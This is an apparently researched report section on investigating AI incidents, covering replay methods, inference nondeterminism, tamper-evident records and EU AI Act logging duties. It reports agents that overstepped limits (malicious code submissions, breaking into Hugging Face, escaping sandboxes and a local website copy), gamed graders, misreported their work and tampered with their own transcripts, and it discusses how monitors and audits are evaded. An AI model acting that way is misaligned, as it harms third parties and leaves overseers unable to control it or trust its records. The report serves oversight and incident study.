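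### Three kinds of replay

Replay means running a recorded incident again, unchanged or with one factor altered. Investigators use the word for three procedures that support different conclusions.

| Procedure | What investigators do | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reading back | Run the scaffold again but feed it the model's recorded outputs | How the scaffold, checks and tools handled those outputs |
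| Re-execution | Give the model the recorded input again under the same conditions | Whether the behaviour recurs, and how often |
| Counterfactual replay | Re-execute with one factor changed | Whether that factor affects how often the behaviour occurs |

If the firm feeds the recorded order back into the scaffold, it will find every time that no consent check runs. It can then add the check and confirm that the same order no longer goes through. The firm can do this without access to the model, but it will not learn why the model placed the order.

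Counterfactual replay can partly answer that question. Suppose the model places the order in 40 of 100 re-executions, but in only 2 of 100 after the firm removes document 417 from the input. In that case, the document made the order much more likely, although the model could place it without the document. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that a deployer can replay an incident only with the components it can access. The firm can restore its old documents and prompts, but it cannot replay the incident if the provider has withdrawn the August model.

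Tool calls also complicate replay. A replay connected to the real broker would buy Product Q again, so investigators have to use recorded or simulated tool results. Recorded results are faithful, but they cover only the calls the model made the first time. A simulator can answer any call, but its answers may be unrealistic, and the model may detect this.

### Why identical inputs give different outputs

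Re-execution often produces different text, even with the right model and every setting restored. One reason is that the server chooses tokens at random. Operators can remove this source of variation by reusing the recorded seed or by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the server always take the most likely token, but in practice the answers still vary.

The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

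(1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000 + 4 → 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

In the first line, the machine rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and loses both fours. In the second, it adds the fours together first, and their sum is large enough to change the rounded total. A model performs billions of such additions for each token. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in a total can change which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

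*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, shows that a user can get different answers to the same request mainly because of changes in batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The calculations that produce a model's answer generally add numbers in a fixed order for a given batch size, but that order can change when the batch size does. Many engineers had instead blamed the chips, whose thousands of parallel calculations can finish in an unpredictable order. But when a GPU repeated the same multiplication of two large tables of numbers 1,000 times, every result was identical to the last bit. The server would also repeat its answers exactly if it received the same combination of requests.

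To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

The company then rewrote the relevant calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The fix slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version, about 60 percent longer than with the standard software. Thinking Machines says it had not tried hard to optimise the improved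 version.

The fix is most useful if the provider was already running it when the incident happened. If the provider installs it afterwards, the model will give the same answer on every replay, but not necessarily the answer in the record. Even with the fix, results can change with a different chip or software version. Where an exact match is impossible, investigators can replay the incident many times and count how often the behaviour recurs. AISI did this after an incident in its own tests.

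### The AISI incident of July 2026

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must find a protected piece of data. It ran seven models 122 times in all, including 43 runs of Mythos 5, and deliberately gave the agents internet access. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff discovered that Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. A human reviewer had refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

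A review of all 122 runs found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21 percent, were affected. This is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would take such actions independently, because one agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

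UK AISI identified several contributing factors. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The agents had open internet access, and nobody had told them not to target people. Mythos 5 had also called the people it targeted "personas", which suggested that it attacked them because it thought they were part of the exercise.

### How AISI replayed it

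UK AISI published its replay on 23 October 2026. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the aim as finding out how alignment failures contributed to the incident. A model is aligned if it reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given.

The original runs were so long that the scaffold periodically replaced the agents' history with a summary, a step called compaction. Järviniemi and colleagues made such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They removed misleading wording, for example by changing "personas" to "people". They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, that the apparent link to the exercise was a coincidence of names, and that the attack would affect real people.

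The researchers tested nine versions of the summary, with 0 to 16 clarifications in steps of two, and ran each version 25 times, for a total of 225 runs per model. The model had up to 50 turns and no internet access. Claude Opus 5 simulated the tool results using information from the original transcripts. It also judged whether the attack had continued, counting preparation for an attack as continuing. In separate runs, the researchers stopped the model and asked it directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

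All of these runs were counterfactual replays. Even the version with no clarifications started from an edited summary, so AISI never re-executed the incident unchanged.

With all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, even though about four were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. The researchers then added a "DO NOT ATTACK" section to the summary, with an instruction to undo what the model had already done to the maintainer. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

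### What the replay established about cause

The results count against the simplest version of the "personas" explanation, which is that Mythos 5 attacked because it lacked evidence that the maintainer was real. When the researchers supplied that evidence, the attacks continued at the same rate. The misleading words in the original summary were not necessary for the attacks either, since Mythos 5 continued attacking without them.

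A direct prohibition reduced the number of runs with attacks from 25 to 3, which makes the missing instruction a plausible contributing cause of the original incident. The test was imperfect because AISI would normally put such an instruction in the prompt rather than in a summary, and the added section contained more than a prohibition.

The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 received the same summaries and never continued the attack. But it more often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, so it may have behaved well because it suspected a test. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis because it so often suspected a simulation. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 9 percent of its runs, so its results are easier to trust.

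In the 25 runs with 16 clarifications, the researchers also asked Mythos 5 after every turn whether the maintainer was real. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. Opus 5 reviewed the tool results from those runs and found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, no evidence in six and supporting evidence in one, so new information does not explain the trend. Järviniemi and colleagues interpret the trend as "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue with the task.

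They suspect that training rewarded such reasoning, but they had no information about how Anthropic trained the model and call their evidence relatively indirect. An outside replay can show how a model behaves under certain conditions, but tracing that behavior to its training requires the developer's records.

The replay also does not explain why the attack began. The replay started after Mythos 5 had chosen its target and posted a bug report containing hidden instructions for AI coding tools, and a model might continue a plan that it would not have started. To look at earlier stages, AISI invented 100 scenarios in which the agent had failed at a cybersecurity task but had not yet attacked anyone. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of 500 runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent of 300, and Opus 5.5 in none of 300. The behaviour was therefore not limited to one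 transcript, but these scenarios were not replays of the July incident.

The researchers also did not vary the faulty task prompt or switch the cyber filters back on, so the published replay cannot show how much either contributed.

### How many replays are enough

A result of 25 out of 25 is easy to interpret, but many harmful behaviours are much rarer. If the replays are independent, the arithmetic is the same as for random chip inspections. If a behaviour recurs in 3 percent of replays, there is about a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once in 100 replays (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The next table repeats this calculation for other rates.

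| True rate of the behaviour | Chance of at least one recurrence in 100 replays | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 3% | 95% | 99 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

Showing that a factor caused the behaviour takes more replays than reproducing the behaviour once. Suppose the financial assistant places the bad order in 3 of 100 replays, and in none of 100 after the firm removes document 417. Even if the document had no effect, all three orders would fall in the first group about one time in eight. The firm would need several hundred replays before it could reasonably blame the document. But in AISI's test of the prohibition, 25 runs of each version were plenty, because the attack rate fell from 100 percent to 12 percent. The 12 percent figure comes from 3 attacks in 25 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 31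 percent.

These calculations fail if one replay can influence another. Investigators should reset files, accounts and stored memory before each run, or they will repeat the problem AISI had in July, when agents reused what earlier agents had left behind.

### When the behaviour never recurs

If the firm replays the conversation of 14 October 100 times under the right conditions and the assistant never orders Product Q, the true rate of such orders is probably below about 3 percent. The provider might argue that this clears its model, but the result is too weak to show that. An assistant that misbehaves in one conversation in a thousand would pass this test nine times out of ten, and with 10,000 conversations a week it would cause about ten incidents.

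The replay may also not have matched the original conditions. The provider may have updated the model, somebody may have corrected document 417, or the 14 messages that the scaffold removed from the input may have influenced an earlier step that the replay skipped. The model may have recognised that the broker was simulated. The original answer may have come from a temporary server fault, like the compiler bug that Anthropic could not reproduce in one of its models. Before drawing conclusions, investigators can test the set-up by replaying ordinary conversations from the same week. If the model's responses do not match the record, the replay differs from the original system in some way they have not found.

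Starting a replay later in the transcript can make a rare behaviour easier to study. If the assistant went wrong only after an unusual remark at step 5, replays from step 1 will seldom reproduce that remark, but a replay from step 6 can start with it already in the transcript. AISI's replay began shortly before the critical action for a similar reason. However, investigators cannot use such a replay to explain the steps before its starting point.

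The provider can also calculate the behaviour's probability without waiting for it to recur, by running the recorded input through the model and checking the probability it assigns to each token of the recorded output. The exact wording of any long answer is improbable, so the calculation is most useful for a short decision, such as the choice between "place order" and "ask client". If the model gives "place order" a probability of 2 percent, the order was rare but unsurprising over thousands of conversations. If the probability is one in a billion, a different model or input is a likelier explanation. A fingerprint or signed answer saved on 14 October would then help the firm find out which.

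## How far a record can be trusted when the AI system helped to write it

Every replay of the financial assistant's order starts from the record of 14 October, and the assistant supplied much of that record. Its model produced the reasoning and the tool call, and the scaffold recorded them. This matters little for an assistant that can only write messages and place orders, but agents that can run commands on a computer may be able to reach the software that records them. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents altered entries in their own transcripts during the same days that they were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

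### Ranking evidence by its independence

Evidence is independent of an AI system to the extent that the system cannot influence the evidence's contents. The table ranks the evidence about the order of 14 October from least to most independent.

| Source | Example | Who could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The model's account of itself | The reasoning summary, according to which the client wants lower risk | The model, without any special access |
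| The scaffold's record | The entry "order accepted" | Anyone who controls the scaffold or its machine, which may include the agent |
| A separate system's record | The broker's own list of orders | The broker, or someone who breaks into its systems |

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) shows that a model's own account of its actions can be unreliable. In its experiment, coding agents had to pass tests while following a specification, and some broke the specification to pass. The researchers logged every action in a place the agents could not reach, so they could compare what the agents did with how they described it. The agents that cheated almost always acknowledged the conflict in their reasoning, but only 30 percent clearly described it in their accounts. Over one in five described their code as compliant when it was not, so an investigator with only those descriptions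 would have wrongly cleared them.

A more independent record may contain less information. The broker's list can confirm that somebody ordered Product Q for €48,000, but not why. The reasoning summary is the easiest of the three to falsify, yet it contains the only direct evidence of the assistant's purpose. An investigator can use the ranking to decide which record to prefer when two of them conflict, but the weaker one is still worth keeping.

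Whoever checks the record also needs to be independent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades audits on their independence. In one example, an agent compares a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts, and the company's internal auditors repeat the comparison with a second agent, built on the same model family and working from the provider's logs. The paper grades this audit 0 because an instruction hidden in a supplier's note could fool both agents in the same way. An outside firm using another vendor's model and a program with fixed rules would do better. The fixed rules would catch a duplicate invoice every time, and the hidden instruction would have to fool two unrelated models. If each model missed such instructions one time in five, and their failures were independent, both would miss one in 25. Two copies of the same model might both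 miss nearly one in five. The paper bases its grades on each audit's design and has not measured how real audits perform.

### From "it is in the transcript" to "it happened"

Suppose a transcript shows that an agent ran a harmless test and then stopped. An investigator who concludes that this is what happened relies on several premises:

1. Nobody has altered the transcript since the scaffold wrote it.
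2. The scaffold recorded the action that the agent took and the result that the action produced.
3. The transcript leaves out nothing that would change the conclusion.
4. If the conclusion concerns the agent's purpose, the reasoning trace reflects how the model reached its decision.
5. Whoever read the transcript understood it correctly.

Hash chains and outside witnesses support only the first premise. The other premises need different evidence, and the July incident raised doubts about all of them.

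### Two months of warnings

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent internal research model. In this benchmark, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. The agents worked in isolated environments, but they could install software from an internal package store called Artifactory. OpenAI's 2026 technical report on the incident shows that agents had been misusing this store since May.

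| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another in the package store during training | No response reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | Around this time, an internal OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
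| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level break-in and took the store offline |
| 7–8 July | Built a new message board and reached the internet again after tests resumed | No alert reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face locked them out on the 13th and disclosed a security incident on the 16th |
| 19 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | An alert prompted OpenAI to investigate and stop the ExploitGym runs |
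| 20 July | | OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their two investigations |

Much of the necessary evidence existed well before the attack. Responders on 27 June had already linked the suspicious traffic to an improvised message board. But when OpenAI repaired the package store in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know the board existed or what the communication meant. The tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

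The alert that exposed the attack on Hugging Face was triggered by the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, not by the attack itself. It came eight days after an agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

### What METR and Redwood Research found

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident, on terms agreed with the company, and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning traces, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the main message board with more than 70,000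 messages and files.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them communicated on the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of those involved ran on the internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the agents on the board probably could not solve their tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out the flags by a forbidden method. Their reasoning traces show that they expected a grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. But OpenAI's grader never read the transcripts, so the agents could simply have submitted the flags.

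Wijk and colleagues found that at least a fifth of the agents in the sample expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7 percent, contained altered entries. All the alterations they found were small experiments and easy to spot. Some agents tried to remove entries after the event, but the researchers saw none succeed.

### Which premises held

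An investigator who had trusted every entry in those 96 transcripts would have been wrong about some of the agents' actions. The 7 percent figure is also a minimum. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler alterations and found none, but they point out that skilled tampering would be harder to notice. Their search may therefore have missed some.

OpenAI's own report seems more reassuring, stating that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be correct if the graders and monitors use a different copy of the record from the transcripts given to the outside investigators. Neither report settles whether they do. If an untouched copy exists, comparing it with the transcripts would reveal every alteration, including subtle ones that a reader might miss.

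Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and an unknown number ended too early. To estimate how much was missing, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their sample accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90 percent of it. This method is the same as reconciling the financial assistant's orders with the broker's, but applied to a sample. It could not measure what agents had told one another outside the board, and the investigators found signs that some had exchanged files through outside services.

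The board was not a fully independent check, because it was part of the package store, over which agents had gained administrator rights by the end of the period. OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. They think it unlikely that the copy was materially altered, but cannot rule it out. The agreement between the board and the transcripts is still some evidence that messages were not hidden, since an agent would have had to remove a message from both to hide it from this comparison.

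Nobody could read all this material in six days, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. Its agents used API credits worth about $400,000 and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked samples by hand, but some errors went unnoticed for a while, and they expect others remain. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made the agents' conduct look better than it was. It was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying about the transcripts, but they are not confident that they would have.

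By the standard of *Who Audits Whom*, the investigators were independent but their software and data were not, because both came from the company under investigation. This dependence affects some findings more than others. Simple text searches can identify the transcripts that mention the board and sort most of its messages, so the approximate amount of communication is fairly certain. Accounts of what particular agents intended depend more on the passages that the analysis agents selected and summarised.

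### Reasoning traces as evidence

Reasoning traces were among the best evidence in this investigation. They showed that the agents knew they were breaking the rules, which a server log would not have shown. According to OpenAI, the models were "highly explicit" in the traces about trying to deceive the grader. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, even though the grader they imagined might have read it too. OpenAI also searched the traces of past training and evaluation runs and found that cheating had increased during the training that produced the internal research model.

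Such evidence is available only if the model has to write down its reasoning to complete the task and does not tailor the text to a reader. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, described reasoning traces as a unique opportunity for oversight but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation were likely to change.

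The UK AI Security Institute has since tested the relevant properties in new models before their release. On 2 December 2026 it published a summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), and a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). According to the technical report, many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

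*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test of how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. This makes a trace with no sign of a plan weaker evidence that the model had none. The test does not show how much of an attack a model could plan without writing it down, because planning an attack differs from solving a competition problem.

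In another test, researchers told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to do it throughout reasoning that ran to tens of thousands of words. The test did not measure how often models hide things unprompted.

A monitor that sees only a model's actions, and not its reasoning, can also miss misbehavior. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while such a monitor checked their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the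 most complicated actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

The trend may be a by-product of ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, improves the model's ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models can increase its control over what its reasoning trace contains. The paper describes both abilities as imperfect measures of how easily people can monitor a model, but predicts that monitoring through reasoning traces will become harder as models improve.

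An incriminating trace is stronger evidence than an innocent one. If a trace describes a plan to deceive the grader and the agent's actions match it, the agent very probably had that plan, because it had little reason to invent one. An honest agent would write a trace that describes honest work, but so might a deceptive agent that planned silently or had learned to leave the plan out.

### When more auditing improves the hiding

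A company that distrusts its agents' records might audit more of them. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) uses an economic model to show that more auditing deters some violations and makes the remaining ones better hidden. In the model, an agent compares what it would gain by breaking a rule with the expected penalty, and it can also spend resources to conceal what it did.

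In an example with invented numbers, an agent loses 10 points if an audit catches it breaking a rule. If it breaks the rule openly, an audit always finds the violation. If it hides the violation, it always loses 1 point, but the chance that an audit finds the violation falls to 20 percent.

| Share of runs audited | Expected cost of an open violation | Expected cost of a hidden violation | Violator's cheaper choice | Chance that the violator is caught |
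|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 | 1 + 0.08 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.16 | Open | 8% |
| 30% | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.6 | Hidden | 6% |

The extra audits deter every agent that stands to gain between 0.8 and 1.6 points. Agents that stand to gain more still commit violations, but they now hide them and are caught less often. A company that counted only the violations it found would overestimate the improvement.

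Unlike employers, AI developers can choose the size of the penalty used in training. Suppose the penalty is raised to 100 points, a fifth of runs are audited, and an audit has a one-in-five chance of finding a hidden violation. An agent that hides a violation then expects to lose 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 100 = 5 points, which is enough to deter any agent that would gain less than that. But if hiding destroys the evidence completely, the agent loses only 1 point however large the penalty and however frequent the audits, so an agent that would gain 2 points will always go ahead.

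Gans and Holden prove a general version of this result. Rare random audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot learn in advance whether an audit is coming, and the penalty can be larger than losing the task's reward. Keeping records where an agent cannot tamper with them therefore helps even before any incident, because it makes the threat of an audit credible. If agents can erase the evidence, developers have to make hiding it harder or make violations less rewarding, for example by giving agents credit for stopping.

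Gans and Holden argue that in the July incident, the evidence of the main violation survived the known attempts to alter it, but the other two conditions were not met. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification from a task that many of them could not solve anyway, and those that thought they were already disqualified expected no further penalty. OpenAI had also fixed the grading method in advance, which gave the agents a reason to investigate it. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which also models the incident, likewise concludes that a more credible check on how agents got their answers gives them more reason to tamper with the evidence. It adds that this is not an argument against auditing.

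Penalties during training can have a similar effect. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models training with a monitor that is assumed to catch 90 percent of open cheating but only 10 percent of concealed cheating. When the developer penalises whatever the monitor catches, the agent ends up working honestly on tasks it can solve and concealing its cheating on tasks it cannot. The outcome changes if the agent earns a large enough reward for correctly reporting that a task has no solution. The result applies to an agent that knows which tasks are solvable.

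These models assume that agents calculate their odds of getting caught, which real agents may not do. In the coding experiment, a third of the cheating agents did consider whether they would be caught. But a warning that someone would review the work deterred only one AI model, while a single sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in all of them. Stating the rule seems to take less effort than auditing, but it was not enough in July, when agents told to use only the specified flaw spent days looking for ways around that instruction.

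### One incident seen from both sides

Corroboration means confirming one record with another that is unlikely to share its errors. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations this way on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after its systems were broken into. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package store. The agents had penetrated both companies, so they could have reached either set of records. But so many specific matches were very unlikely to be a coincidence, and they pointed to OpenAI's agents before anyone had to interpret a transcript.

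In a smaller incident in October 2026, agents run by Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, targeted the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Both organisations published reports on 13 November. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in which agents probed its site and impersonated its staff, and states that no private data was accessed.

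*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) summarises both accounts. Trajectory Labs had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch AI's live website for benchmark answers that did not exist, and tried to exploit the site. Trajectory Labs then redirected them to a local copy, but they worked out that it was a copy and twice found their way back to the live site. A manager's medical leave had left a gap in oversight.

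Each organisation had information that the other lacked. Epoch AI could not have learned from its own systems that the task was impossible or that the agents had recognised the copy. Trajectory Labs could see what its agents attempted, but Epoch AI was better placed to establish whether they had reached private data. The two accounts support each other where they overlap, as on the attempts to exploit the site. An agent that misreported its work to Trajectory Labs could not also have changed Epoch AI's records without breaking into Epoch AI's systems.

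The two organisations published on the same day, which suggests that they were in contact, so their written accounts may be less independent than the records behind them. Neely concedes that both also had reputations to protect, but he thinks each stayed honest because it knew the other would publish. He says that no regulator had required either organisation to publish. Epoch AI later proposed that evaluators obtain consent before a test, monitor it while it runs and report on it fully afterwards.

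## What the law requires to be recorded, kept and reported

Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs published their reports voluntarily, but the law can impose four separate duties: to build a system that can log, to keep the logs, to hand them over on request, and to report incidents. A company can meet one of these and fail the others. For example, a recruitment tool might write detailed logs that its owner deletes every week, or a developer might report an incident on time without having kept any records that would explain it.

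The EU AI Act imposes all four duties, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk.

| Duty | Who has it | Provision | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a system that can log | Provider | Article 12 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Keep the logs | Provider and deployer, each for the logs under its control | Articles 19 and 26(6) | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Give authorities access to the logs | Provider | Article 21 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
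| Report serious incidents | Provider, with information from the deployer | Article 73 | 2 August 2026, but with little effect so far |

### Which systems, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws. Annex III of the Act lists the sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring people's creditworthiness and identifying faces in a crowd. Annex I lists the product laws, which include those on medical devices and lifts.

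The EU had planned to apply the Annex III rules from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It cites late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up their authorities.

Under the Omnibus, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the new rules apply can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without the logging that Article 12 requires. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit the logging and retention duties for Annex I products where product law already gives equivalent protection. It removes machinery from the Act's main regime and requires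 the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

The postponement covers only Articles 6 to 27. EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, in which the general start date is still 2 August 2026 and the articles on monitoring and incident reports have no later date. Formally, providers of high-risk systems must already report serious incidents, but Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, does not yet apply. An authority could hardly enforce the reporting duty without Article 6, so in practice the duty will probably begin when the postponed articles apply.

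### Building a system that can log

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's official online text, requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Logging must identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must help the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor its operation. The level of traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system".

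Article 12 requires providers to build in the capability to log. A deployer might still switch the logging off, which the Act addresses indirectly by requiring deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use. Article 12 also does not mention tamper-evidence, so a log that an administrator can edit could satisfy its wording.

Only one kind of system gets a list of specific fields. Remote biometric identification means recognising people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. These systems must be able to record at least:

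- when each use started and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

The last item refers to Article 14(5), which normally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

Suppose police use a system from 08:00 to 20:00 to compare faces at a railway station with a watchlist. At 14:12 the system flags a passer-by, and two officers confirm the match and arrest the wrong man. The minimum record contains the period of use, the watchlist, the man's image and the names of the officers. Investigators can compare the man's image with the watchlist themselves and ask the officers what they saw.

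The minimum does not include the software version, the similarity score or the threshold for declaring a match. Without these, investigators might not discover that an update the week before had made false matches more common. They also cannot tell from matches alone how many faces the system scanned or how many wanted people it missed. But logging every face would create a record of everyone who used the station, which is a good reason not to require it.

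For all other high-risk systems, the provider decides which events are relevant. Article 12 does not expressly require providers to record the exact text that a model received, its tool calls or the chain of delegated authority, although a provider could conclude that its system needs to record them.

### Keeping the logs

Providers and deployers must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Data-protection law or other rules can change that period. The German privacy blog datenschutz-notizen notes that each party must keep only the logs under its own control. The provider of a recruitment tool therefore has most of the duty when the tool runs on its servers, but an employer that runs the tool on its own machines must keep the logs itself. Financial institutions keep their logs with the records that financial law already requires.

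Six months is short for harm that takes time to notice. If such a tool rejects an applicant on 10 January 2028 and she learns in September that it had been marking down people from her district, the employer may already have deleted the entry in July. The deletion would be lawful only if six months was also an "appropriate" period. An authority might decide that it was not, but the entry would still be gone.

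A third company may control part of the record. If the recruitment tool sends its requests to a rented model, the model's developer holds the server logs but is not the provider of the high-risk system. The Omnibus keeps the requirement that the two companies agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The Act does not list logs among the terms of this agreement, so a careful provider would add access to them.

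### Handing the logs over

Under Article 21, an authority that makes a reasoned request can obtain the documents needed to show that a system complies, as well as the automatically generated logs that the provider controls. Deployers have a more general duty to cooperate with authorities. The market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act can also see training and test data, and can demand source code if they need it to assess compliance and other ways of checking have failed.

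Under the Omnibus, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, request a system's documentation from the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. They keep any powers that other laws give them to ask a company directly.

These powers reach existing records. If a provider never logged which document its system had retrieved, an authority can penalise the inadequate logging but cannot recover the document's identity from it. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the main provider and deployer duties. Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1 percent. (For small companies, the lower of the two figures is the limit.)

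### Monitoring and reporting

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data about a system's performance for as long as the system is in use. Some of that data will come from deployers' logs. The Commission was originally required to prescribe a binding template for the monitoring plan. It now only has to issue guidance with a template, by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Providers must still have a monitoring system and a plan.

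A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, the provider must report it as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest date depends on the harm:

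- two days after becoming aware of an infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement
- ten days after becoming aware of a death
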